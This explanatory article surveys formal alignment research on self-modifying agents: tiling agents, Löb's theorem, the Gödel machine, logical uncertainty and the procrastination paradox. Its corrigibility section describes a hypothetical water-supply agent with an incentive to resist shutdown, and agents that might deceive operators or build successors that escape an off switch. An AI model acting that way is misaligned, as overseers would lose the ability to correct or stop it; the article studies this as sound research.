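# Progress on tiling agents, logical uncertainty and corrigibility in formal AI alignment research

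## Self-modifying agents and the three problems they pose

Tiling agents, logical uncertainty and corrigibility are three topics in the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that reliably pursue goals good for people. All three concern agents, which are systems, usually programs, that take in information and choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers on tiling agents ask when an agent can trust the new agents it builds. Those who study logical uncertainty ask how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to settle. Those who study corrigibility look for agents that accept correction and shutdown by the people who run them. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, and people close to it. The work consists mostly of definitions and theorems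 about idealised agents, and all three problems arise for an agent that can change its own code.

### Rewriting oneself as building a successor

Suppose a program runs a city's water supply, opening valves, scheduling pumps and planning a week ahead. It has written a version of itself that plans a hundred times faster, and must decide whether to install the new version.

The present code has to compare a future in which it goes on running the pumps with one in which different code runs them. The comparison is the same whether the program overwrites itself, which most people would call an upgrade to the same program, or starts the new code on a second machine, hands over the controls and switches itself off. Alignment theorists therefore treat self-modification as building a successor and replacing oneself with it, and they use the word "successor" in both cases. An example in *Vingean reflection*,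 a page on the discussion site LessWrong, extends the idea to thinking longer, which hands the decision to a later self. A chess player able to model itself will not spend another minute thinking if it expects the extra thoughts to aim at losing.

Textbook models of rational choice leave all this out because they place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the gap with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head and never needs to consider whether he himself will change. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it and made of the same parts, so she can alter herself and has to worry that an alteration will change her goals for the worse.

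It is unclear whether real AI systems will rewrite themselves this deliberately. Demski's *Understanding Trust* gives two reasons to study the case anyway: powerful systems may gain access to their own source code or neural weights, and studying it is a sensible precaution even for designers who think they have ruled out such access.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known earlier proposal for a program that improves itself safely relies on expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome *o*:

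EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Suppose the new planner gives the water program a 90 per cent chance of a week with utility 120 and a 10 per cent chance of a burst main with utility 0. Installing it then has an expected utility of 108. If keeping the old planner has a utility of 100, a program that maximises expected utility installs the new one.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, asked for more than a favourable estimate. His machine changes its code only after it has proved that the change raises expected utility. Its goal, in the standard version, is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of its life:

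u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* the state of its environment, *r* the reward at each time step and *T* the last step. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, which may be quite poor, and a routine that searches for proofs. It also starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial software, the rewards and costs of its actions, and whatever its designers know about the environment.

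While the problem solver interacts with the world, the proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of the machine's code, each paired with an attempted proof. Only six instructions can alter a proof, and none of them can insert an incorrect theorem, so the machine doesn't need to check proofs separately. The searcher looks for a proof that running the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

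If such a machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber includes that chance in the value of waiting, so a proof that the present rewrite beats waiting also proves that further search is not worthwhile. The machine therefore won't accept a small improvement when it would be better to keep searching. In this sense, each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial search strategy.

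The machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, and remarked that where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". This dismisses the problem a little too quickly, because engineers install unproved improvements every day on the basis of tests and experience, and an agent that refused to do so would miss most of the improvements useful to it. The proofs themselves also pose a difficulty. If the new code will act on proofs, the old code has to establish something about what the new code will prove and whether those conclusions will be true.

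### What a theory can prove about itself

Stating that difficulty exactly requires some logic. A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms that a program can list, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has axioms for adding one, addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction. By induction, if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number.

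PA can express statements about what programs do, because program texts and memory states are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings. Proofs are also strings, so "φ is provable in T" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians abbreviate as □φ. It means that some number encodes a proof of φ from the axioms of the theory T, which leaves open whether φ is true.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it produces a theory that is consistent but not sound, because the new axiom is false.

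That example relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, which states that a consistent theory T containing Peano arithmetic does not prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. The soundness schema for T is the set of statements "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. When φ is 0 = 1, the statement is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this is equivalent to saying that T does not prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. So T cannot prove every statement in its own soundness schema, and Löb's theorem of 1955 extends the restriction well beyond this instance.

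### The Vingean principle

An agent cannot avoid such general questions by checking each of its successor's actions in advance if the successor is smarter than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, described this situation in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) with the example of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. A weak player who tries to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that seems best to the weak player, and would guess the same move for a grandmaster. Yet the weak player can say with confidence that Kasparov will beat the grandmaster. The weak player is predicting that the game will end in one of the positions where Kasparov has won, without predicting the moves that lead there.

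Readers pointed out that one can also predict where a pinball will finish without knowing its path, yet nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another reader replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out that the ball ends in the hole, whereas predicting that Kasparov will win requires knowing that he is trying to, even given the odds of each of his moves.

Yudkowsky and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff later called the general observation the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and alignment, argues that anyone who knew exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. A commenter there objected that a person with enough paper could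 carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand. This is correct, so the principle applies only to reasoners with less computing time than the system they are reasoning about. The water program is one of these, since it would need a hundred hours to retrace one hour of the new planner's work.

The program cannot list the successor's actions, but it may be able to prove that, for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b keeps the water pressure above the minimum. This statement refers to the successor's actions only through the quantifier "for every".

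Standard expected utility theory instead has an agent calculate the value of building a successor from the probability of each outcome, which it ordinarily gets by working out what the successor would do in each situation. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in the paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced, gave this mismatch as a reason to study agents that reason about their successors through formal proofs. They thought it unlikely that real agents would ever base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defended the approach as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

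### Three questions about one upgrade

*Can the water program trust the reasoning of the new version?* Suppose both versions open a valve only after proving, in the same theory, that opening it is safe. The old version could try to argue that the new one will have a proof of safety, so the valve will be safe. This step assumes that the theory is sound. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the desired inference: my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too. Gödel's theorem is the reason to doubt that an agent can make this inference.

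At a meeting in October 2013, several outsiders pressed MIRI on why testing, which is enough for ordinary software, would not be enough for self-modifying agents. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt objects to relying entirely on theorem-proving and doubts that designers must build safety in from the ground up. Yudkowsky replies that "each self modification is a potentially critical failure", because an error in the part of a system that controls its own changes can permanently alter its purpose. The risk accumulates over successive rewrites. If each rewrite independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would survive a thousand rewrites only about 37 per cent of the time.

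Yudkowsky said he accepted statistical guarantees within the conditions they cover: after a thousand good draws from a well-mixed barrel, he would trust the next one. But ten thousand successes in simulation are not draws from the same barrel as the first trial in the real world, and becoming far more intelligent changes conditions that no earlier test could vary. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers combine tests, proofs and spare hardware. Steinhardt thought the comparison weak, since a Mars rover has the advantage of an unusually restricted environment. The change in conditions is a strong reason not to rely on testing alone, but it does not show that useful proofs are within reach, and a proof also covers only the conditions its axioms describe.

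*How should the program weigh mathematical statements that it has no time to prove?* Suppose the new planner is faster because it uses a shortcut that gives correct schedules if a certain statement about networks is true. The program has checked ten million cases and found no exception, but it has no proof. It seems reasonable to be fairly confident, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assigns probability 1 to whatever follows from what the reasoner knows and 0 to whatever contradicts it.

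Soares and Fallenstein explain the point with a box that holds a Rube Goldberg machine, which drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may be unsure where the ball will come out because it does not know which machine is inside, and standard probability theory handles that well. But it may also know every lever and pulley and still be unable to work out the result. This is logical uncertainty, which standard probability theory excludes by assuming logical omniscience, the knowledge of every consequence of what one believes. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent meets this kind of uncertainty whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or of running a piece of software, and installing a successor involves both.

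*Will either version let its operators correct it?* Corrigibility is a disposition to allow such correction, and maximising expected utility works against that disposition. If the water program expects a utility of 100 from carrying on and 0 from a shutdown, preventing the shutdown can raise its expected utility by up to 100. The program has this incentive even without a fear of death, because it serves its goal better while running. Soares and Fallenstein considered penalising deception and manipulation, but expected a capable agent to find behaviour that escapes the technical definition of both. They wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive.

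A program that accepts correction might install a successor for its better planning even if that successor does not accept correction, and an off switch wired to the old version would not stop the new one. Demski and Garrabrant put both trust in successors and corrigibility under "robust delegation", where each agent has all the power in one sense: the first chooses the design, and the successor is far more intelligent. They put logical uncertainty under world modelling, but insist that the headings are parts of a single problem.

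### How the research programme began

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and until 2004 it consisted of Yudkowsky alone. According to Muehlhauser's *2013 in Review* for MIRI, Yudkowsky worked on the design of goal-directed agents from 2003 to 2009, partly with Herreshoff, but the institute published little of this work and from 2006 spent most of its effort on public outreach. MIRI changed direction in early 2013, after a week-long workshop of four people the previous November went surprisingly well. MIRI (2013) announced that it would put its effort into the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its term then for a stably self-improving AI with humane values. One reason was that mathematicians can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's views about the future. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within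 hours of MIRI posting it.

Five workshops followed in 2013, with 35 researchers in total, of whom 15 had doctorates and three held university faculty posts. Paul Christiano and Fallenstein were among the main contributors, and Soares first came that year, after working through several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended reading. At the end of the year MIRI still had only one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser acknowledged Schmidhuber's work as an earlier approach to stable self-improvement, but one that had not produced what MIRI would call a good solution. He also reported that leading researchers most often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to spend. MIRI chose the question of trust between an agent and its successor as its example of a problem already precise enough to give to mathematicians.

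## Why an agent cannot prove that its equal is trustworthy, 2011–2013

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that a successor using the same axioms is trustworthy. Yudkowsky raised this problem in a talk in 2011. He and Herreshoff analyzed it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which they refined at two MIRI workshops with Christiano and Mihaly Barasz. They used the word "tiling" because each agent approves a very similar one, forming a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor.

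When he released the draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave two reasons for modelling such agents with formal proofs. First, proofs from true axioms avoid the risk that otherwise builds up over successive rewrites. Second, a self-rewriting program is, at least in the early stages, reasoning about a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world.

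### An agent that acts only on proofs

In the basic model, the world is deterministic and the agent has a complete description of it. Every outcome either achieves the agent's goal or does not, and doing nothing leads to a harmless default outcome. The agent may perform an action only after proving, in a theory T, that the action leads either to the goal or to the default. For the water program, the goal might be that every district has water all week, and the default might be that the valves stay as the engineers left them.

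One of the available actions is to build a successor that obeys the same rule and uses the same theory T. Let Safe(b) stand for "if the successor performs b, the result is the goal or the default", and recall that □φ means "φ is provable in T". Before it may build the successor, the parent has to complete an argument like this one:

1. If the successor performs an action b, then □Safe(b), because its code lets it act only on such a proof.
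2. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
3. So if the successor performs b, the result is the goal or the default.
4. If the successor performs no action, the default remains.
5. So building the successor leads to the goal or the default.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code and line 4 from its description of the world. Lines 3 and 5 follow by ordinary logic. Line 2 is the soundness schema, and the parent needs it for every action b at once.

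If the parent had the successor's proof, it could skip line 2. Both agents use T, so the parent could copy the proof and derive Safe(b) directly. But then it would have to know beforehand which action the successor will choose and why. The Vingean principle rules that out, so the parent has to trust proofs it hasn't seen.

The same gap appears in agents that compare expected utilities. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, described an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, and takes the fallback if the proof is invalid or missing. Its designers can see that it never does worse than the fallback, provided the theorems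 of T are true. The agent should be able to approve a successor of the same design by repeating its designers' argument. To do so, it needs T to prove, for every property φ,

for all n: if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n),

where T′ is the theory that the successor uses. The designers believed this about T when they built the first agent. The difficulty begins when T′ is T itself, because the agent must then prove the statement inside the very theory whose soundness is in question.

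### Löb's theorem

In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked a similar question about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Gödel had studied one that asserts its own unprovability. Martin Löb answered Henkin three years later with a more general result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. If a theory T at least as strong as Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ.

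The proof adapts an old joke argument that Santa Claus exists, which appears in the Open Logic Project's *Löb’s Theorem*. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then what it states holds, and since X is true, Santa Claus exists. So if X is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what X states, so X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

Löb replaced "true" with "provable in T" and "Santa Claus exists" with φ. Arithmetic really does contain a sentence of this kind. The fixed-point lemma, the same device that Gödel used to build his sentence, supplies a sentence θ for which T proves that θ is equivalent to "if □θ, then φ". The proof also relies on three facts about provability in T:

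- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves that if □A, then □□A.

Suppose, then, that T proves □φ → φ. Each of the following lines is a theorem of T:

1. □θ → □(□θ → φ), from the definition of θ and the first two facts.
2. □θ → (□□θ → □φ), from line 1 and the second fact.
3. □θ → □□θ, which is the third fact.
4. □θ → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □θ → φ, from line 4 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
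6. θ, because line 5 is what θ is equivalent to.
7. □θ, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 5. The Santa Claus argument needs no such supposition, because φ always follows from "φ is true", so it can prove anything. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because T cannot in general infer φ from "φ is provable".

Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because if T proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would prove 0 = 1. Löb's theorem also applies to every other sentence, including sentences about physical objects such as valves. T proves the soundness statement for a sentence φ if and only if it proves φ.

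The parent can therefore use line 2 of its argument only for actions it has already proved safe for itself. In a 2015 MIRI introduction to the theorem, Patrick LaVictoire explained that the institute's papers cited it so often because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

### Weaker successors and finite chains

A designer could try adding the soundness schema to T as an axiom, worded so that it also covers the enlarged theory. Such a theory is easy to write down using the fixed-point lemma, but it proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. It proves every sentence, so an agent that used it would approve every action. Fallenstein and Soares note that in their model, to trust its equal, the parent would have to prove the odd intermediate result that every possible action is at least as good as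 the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy.

If the parent keeps an ordinary consistent theory instead, the argument stops at line 2 and the parent cannot approve its equal. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the parent.

Fallenstein and Soares adjusted their model to imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and found that it faces the same obstacle. Such a machine tries to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing unchanged, but it cannot prove that its current theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine would accept any proposal, and by luck it might accept the best one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a given rewrite does strictly better. The imitation omits some of the original's features, such as its finer treatment of time, but any machine that must use its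 own theory to show that the same theory is reliable will have this problem.

A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. These theories are all consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of infinite number so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. A parent that uses T₇ can complete all five lines for a successor that uses T₆. That successor can build one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor by this argument.

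Starting at an infinite level doesn't stop the countdown from ending. The ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The theory T_ω combines all the Tₙ with finite n, so it contains the soundness schema for each of them. A parent that uses T_ω can choose a successor at any finite level, even one trillion, but no higher, so the countdown from there is finite. Starting above ω only delays the end, since every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

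A trillion rewrites might satisfy a designer, but each step down also reduces mathematical strength. Goodstein sequences give a concrete example of what can be lost. To form one, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, then replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. The sequence from 3, which is 2 + 1, is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4, which is 2², continues with 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, 60 and 83. It also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

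Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. Let φ(n) be the statement that the sequence starting from n does so. Peano arithmetic proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and every other single case. It even proves the general statement that each case is provable:

for all n: □φ(n).

Yet Peano arithmetic does not prove "for all n, φ(n)", as Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982. It lacks only the step from □φ(n) to φ(n). Peano arithmetic plus its own soundness schema has that step, so it proves Goodstein's result immediately.

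A parent using the stronger theory could approve a piece of code for every possible input, while its successor, using plain Peano arithmetic, could approve the same code only for one input at a time. The successor would therefore be worse than its parent at judging programs, even though it was supposed to be an upgrade.

### Repairs that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried several ways to keep the parent's trust without a loss of strength. One was to use an infinite sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory contains the soundness schema for the next. Each agent can then trust a successor that uses the next theory. No theory contains its own soundness schema, so Löb's theorem does not seem to apply.

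The trouble is that all these theories have the same form. Take any proof in T₀ and raise every index in it by one. Each axiom about T₁ turns into the matching axiom about T₂, and the result is a proof in T₁. T₀ is strong enough to prove this fact about its own proofs, so it can reason as follows: if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then T₁ proves 0 = 1, and if T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. T₀ has now proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. The sequence breaks exactly where T₀ recognises that its proofs can be shifted upwards. (The same paper contains a repaired sequence that blocks the shift.)

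A different approach is to relax the rule for action. The designers trust T, so they would be happy for the agent to act on a proof that the action is provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on. One way to make "and so on" precise is to define a condition OK(b) that refers to itself:

OK(b) holds if Safe(b) holds or if OK(b) is provable.

The agent performs b once it has proved OK(b), but a chain of such proofs need not end in a real proof of safety. By the definition, if OK(b) is provable, then OK(b) holds. This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so T proves OK(b) for every action b, and the agent may take any action, including bursting every main in the city. The condition behaves like Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability and, by Löb's theorem, is provable.

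Counting the layers avoids this problem. Under this version, the agent may perform b if, for some number k, Safe(b) is provably provably … provable, with k layers. A parent that inspects its successor's code learns that if the successor performs b, then some such k exists. To meet its own criterion, the parent needs a specific number of layers for the safety of building the successor, but it can prove only that some number exists. A theory can prove that a number with a certain property exists even when no actual number has it. For example, Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction. To rule this out for T, the parent would again have to assume that what T proves is true.

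The passage would work if the designers fixed k in advance, since a successor that needs k layers would give its parent a proof with k + 1. But then every parent must accept one more layer than its successor does, so the number of layers an agent can accept again drops by one with each successor.

### Four things a solution should provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named four properties they wanted from a full solution. With indefinitely tiling trust, the chain of successors could continue forever without falling below a fixed level of mathematical strength. With reflectively coherent quantified belief, an agent that believes it would accept φ(n) for each number n would also believe that φ(n) holds for all n. Peano arithmetic fails to do this for Goodstein sequences. An agent with reflective trust would trust its own reasoning in general, including conclusions it has yet to reach. Naturalistic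 trust would extend this to reasoning elsewhere in the world, such as a proof computed by a machine the agent has built.

The last requirement rules out a simple solution that uses two rules. Under this solution, actions in the outside world must achieve the goal, while changes to the agent's own code need only leave both rules in force. The agent could then approve rewrites without ever concluding that the new version's actions will be safe. But the boundary between inside and outside is artificial for a machine that is part of the world. An agent barred from making a certain change to its code could build a device outside itself that makes the change. A new processor would also have to cross the boundary when it was plugged in.

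The two authors did not expect the Löbian obstacle to prevent anyone from building AI. In the discussion of the draft, Yudkowsky said that whoever builds a Friendly AI will by default not have been troubled by it, and that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that working on it brought such an AI closer. He also said the paper's content was very far from how a realistic AI would work. The obstacle in this form applies to agents that demand proof, and Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

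One reader of the draft thought these concessions left little reason to do the work. He argued that there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI that research on any single one would almost certainly be irrelevant, and he saw no more reason to choose this model than to treat the AI as something like the Chinese economy. He suggested it might be better to wait until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper on an economy that builds another economy while preserving its basic prices, because any exact model of stable self-modification would let researchers state its limits. He thought his own model had already done this by showing that an untrusted suggester is safe only where new information never overturns an old conclusion, as in logic but not in probability.

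Yudkowsky also compared the work to chess. A program that plays perfectly with unlimited computing power is very far from Deep Blue, he argued, but someone who cannot describe even that program has no hope of writing the practical one. This is a good argument for chess, because Deep Blue runs a shortened version of the perfect player's search, which follows every line to the end. It is much less clear that a practical self-modifying AI would be a shortened version of an agent that acts only on proofs, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could not be certain the two cases were alike.

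## Ways around Löb's theorem for agents that act on proofs, 2012–2025

Löb's theorem stops a parent agent from trusting an equally strong successor only when three conditions hold: both agents use the same consistent theory, the parent needs "if φ is provable, then φ" for every statement φ about safety, and the parent may act only on a proof that the action is safe. A designer can avoid the problem by giving the successor a slightly different theory, by having the parent draw a weaker conclusion from the successor's proofs, or by changing what the agents must prove before they act.

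No way around Löb's theorem can give an agent all four of the properties that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, at least as they stated them. At best, the agent can have a substitute for one of them, which is that its theory T proves "φ(n) holds for all n" whenever it proves that each φ(n) is provable. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gave a short argument that no consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic has this property. Let φ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that each φ(n) is provable, because either n encodes no such proof, which a computation will confirm, or T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then prove that φ(n) holds for all n, it would have proved its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

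### Herreshoff's guarded theories

In the simplest endless sequence of theories, each contains the soundness schema for the next, and the sequence is inconsistent because T₀ can prove that its proofs shift upwards. Herreshoff blocked the shift by putting a condition in front of the schema. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. The theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every sentence φ, the axiom

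if ψ(n), then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can check whether n encodes such a proof. If ZF is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, no n does, so Tₙ proves ψ(n) and with it the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. A water program that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₇, and so on forever. Every agent in the chain has at least the strength of Peano arithmetic plus a soundness schema, so the chain has the first property on the list, indefinitely tiling trust.

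The proof that T₀ is consistent begins by supposing that a guard fails:

1. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, so that ψ(N) is false for some number N.
2. The extra axioms of T_N are then true automatically, because their condition is false. So T_N is sound.
3. The theory just before T_N adds only the claim that T_N's theorems are true, so it is sound too. Repeating this step leads down to T₀.
4. ZF together with the axiom "ZF is inconsistent" therefore proves that T₀ is consistent.
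5. By Gödel's theorem, that strange combination is itself consistent, provided that ZF is.
6. If T₀ really were inconsistent, some finite proof would show it, and ZF could check that proof. The combination in line 5 would then contradict itself. So T₀ is consistent.

The supposition in line 1 is false, but the theories end up proving it. Roughly, if every guard held, one could delete them all, and the unguarded sequence is inconsistent. A more careful derivation uses A for the statement "ψ(n) holds for every n":

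1. Tₙ + A proves ψ(n), so it has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. One instance reads "if Tₙ₊₁ proves not-A, then not-A". Since A is an axiom here, it follows that Tₙ₊₁ does not prove not-A, which means that Tₙ₊₁ + A is consistent.
2. Let E be the statement "for some n, Tₙ + A is consistent". By line 1, every theory Tₙ + A proves E.
3. Peano arithmetic plus E can now prove its own consistency. By E, some Tₙ + A is consistent, and that theory contains Peano arithmetic and proves E, so no contradiction can follow from the two.
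4. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic plus E is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that every Tₙ + A is inconsistent, so every Tₙ proves not-A.

Each theory thus proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but also proves that ψ fails for some number. These results don't formally contradict each other, because no proof names the failing number. But they make the theories unsound, and an agent that uses them has a false belief about arithmetic. A false belief about proofs in set theory might conceivably not lead the agent to harm something practical, such as a water supply.

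### The procrastination paradox

A simple problem described by Fallenstein and Soares shows that it can do harm. An agent's only goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. At each time step the agent can press it or do nothing, and if it does nothing, the same code faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will be pressed anyway. The goal is achieved in both cases, so the agent need not press the button now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

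Fallenstein and Soares proved this formally using their model of an agent with a safe fallback. The fallback is to press the button, which has a utility of 1. Waiting has whatever utility the next version of the agent obtains, and the agent may wait if it can prove that this is at least as good as pressing. The next version will either press, for a utility of 1, or wait because it has proved that waiting has a utility of at least 1. If the agent's theory implies that such proofs are always right, the agent can prove that waiting has a utility of at least 1, so it may wait.

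Agents using Herreshoff's theories fail in the same way, because each agent has the soundness schema for the next agent's theory. In *Vingean reflection*, Demski traced the failure to self-trust: the agent believes that its future self will achieve the goal, so it is willing to put the goal off. The theories still avoid contradicting themselves, because the false theorem makes them true only under interpretations that contain extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. A guard can fail at one of these numbers, and the press can happen at that "time step", which no real agent will reach.

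A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compared the agent's argument to an induction without a base case. Each step relies on the next one, and nothing shows that the chain ends. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown that its successors must follow, one of the agents will press the button. The descending theories T₇, T₆ and so on are such a countdown. The agent that reaches T₀ cannot trust another successor by that argument, so it has to press. For the same reason, Fallenstein and Soares described the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox. An agent that uses ZFC and has no way to trust an equally strong successor presses the button at once.

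The paradox is a useful test for soundness, although some readers doubted that it is worth solving, since no real machine can postpone a task through infinitely many steps. A deadline would force the last agent to press the button, and if pressing later is worth less, each delay loses value. These are good reasons not to expect a real system to procrastinate forever. But each decision to wait rests on a theorem that someone will press the button, so if every agent waits, they have proved something false. Fallenstein and Soares noted that a system by Christiano and others, which used probabilities in place of proofs, had almost the same problem.

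Fallenstein later found an endless sequence of theories that are all sound. One way to build such a sequence is to keep Herreshoff's guard but weaken what it protects:

if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The earlier consistency proof still works, and it now shows that every extra axiom is true. The parent now trusts its successor's proofs only for statements of the form "for every t, P(t)", where a computer can check each P(t). If Tₙ₊₁ proved such a statement although P(40) was false, it could also prove by computation that P(40) was false, so it would be inconsistent. "The pressure stays above the minimum up to hour t" can serve as P(t) if the environment is computable. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not have the required form, because no finite check could refute it, so the parent can't leave pressing the button to its successor.

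Fallenstein and Soares showed that the restriction still permits comparisons of total utility over an infinite future, provided that the utilities are computable and later steps count for less, so that the weights of all the steps have a finite sum. If each step's utility lies between 0 and 1, the agent can gain at most the total weight of the remaining steps. "Action *a* is at least as good as the fallback" is then equivalent to the statement that, for all times s and s′, the utility from *a* up to s, plus the total weight after s, is at least the fallback's utility up to s′. Each of these comparisons is a finite calculation.

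### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's other construction lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. It adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for a natural number that no axiom specifies. The theory, T, also contains the following axiom for every formula φ(κ):

if T proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1).

The axiom refers to T's own proofs, which the fixed-point lemma allows. Löb's theorem does not make T inconsistent, because a proof of a statement about κ yields only a statement about κ − 1, and only if κ > 0. When φ is 0 = 1, the axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then T is consistent". T cannot prove that κ > 0, so it cannot prove its own consistency.

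By induction, the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms are automatically true. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is m. Then everything T proves is also true when κ is m, so φ(m) holds whenever T proves φ(κ). This is what the new axioms require when κ is m + 1, so all the axioms are true for that value too. T therefore has no false theorem like the one in Herreshoff's theories.

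Agents that use T may perform an action only after proving that it is safe for κ steps. Suppose the water program considers building a successor that follows the same rule:

1. If the successor performs an action b, then T proves "b is safe for κ steps".
2. If κ > 0, then b is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. Building the successor takes one step, which the parent can check for itself. One safe step followed by κ − 1 safe steps makes κ safe steps.
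4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
5. So building the successor is safe for κ steps.

The parent has met its own standard without knowing what b will be. The successor can then approve another agent by the same argument, and trust can continue forever without weakening. Since T's theorems are true for every value of κ, the designers can read "safe for κ steps" as "safe for a thousand steps", or any other number.

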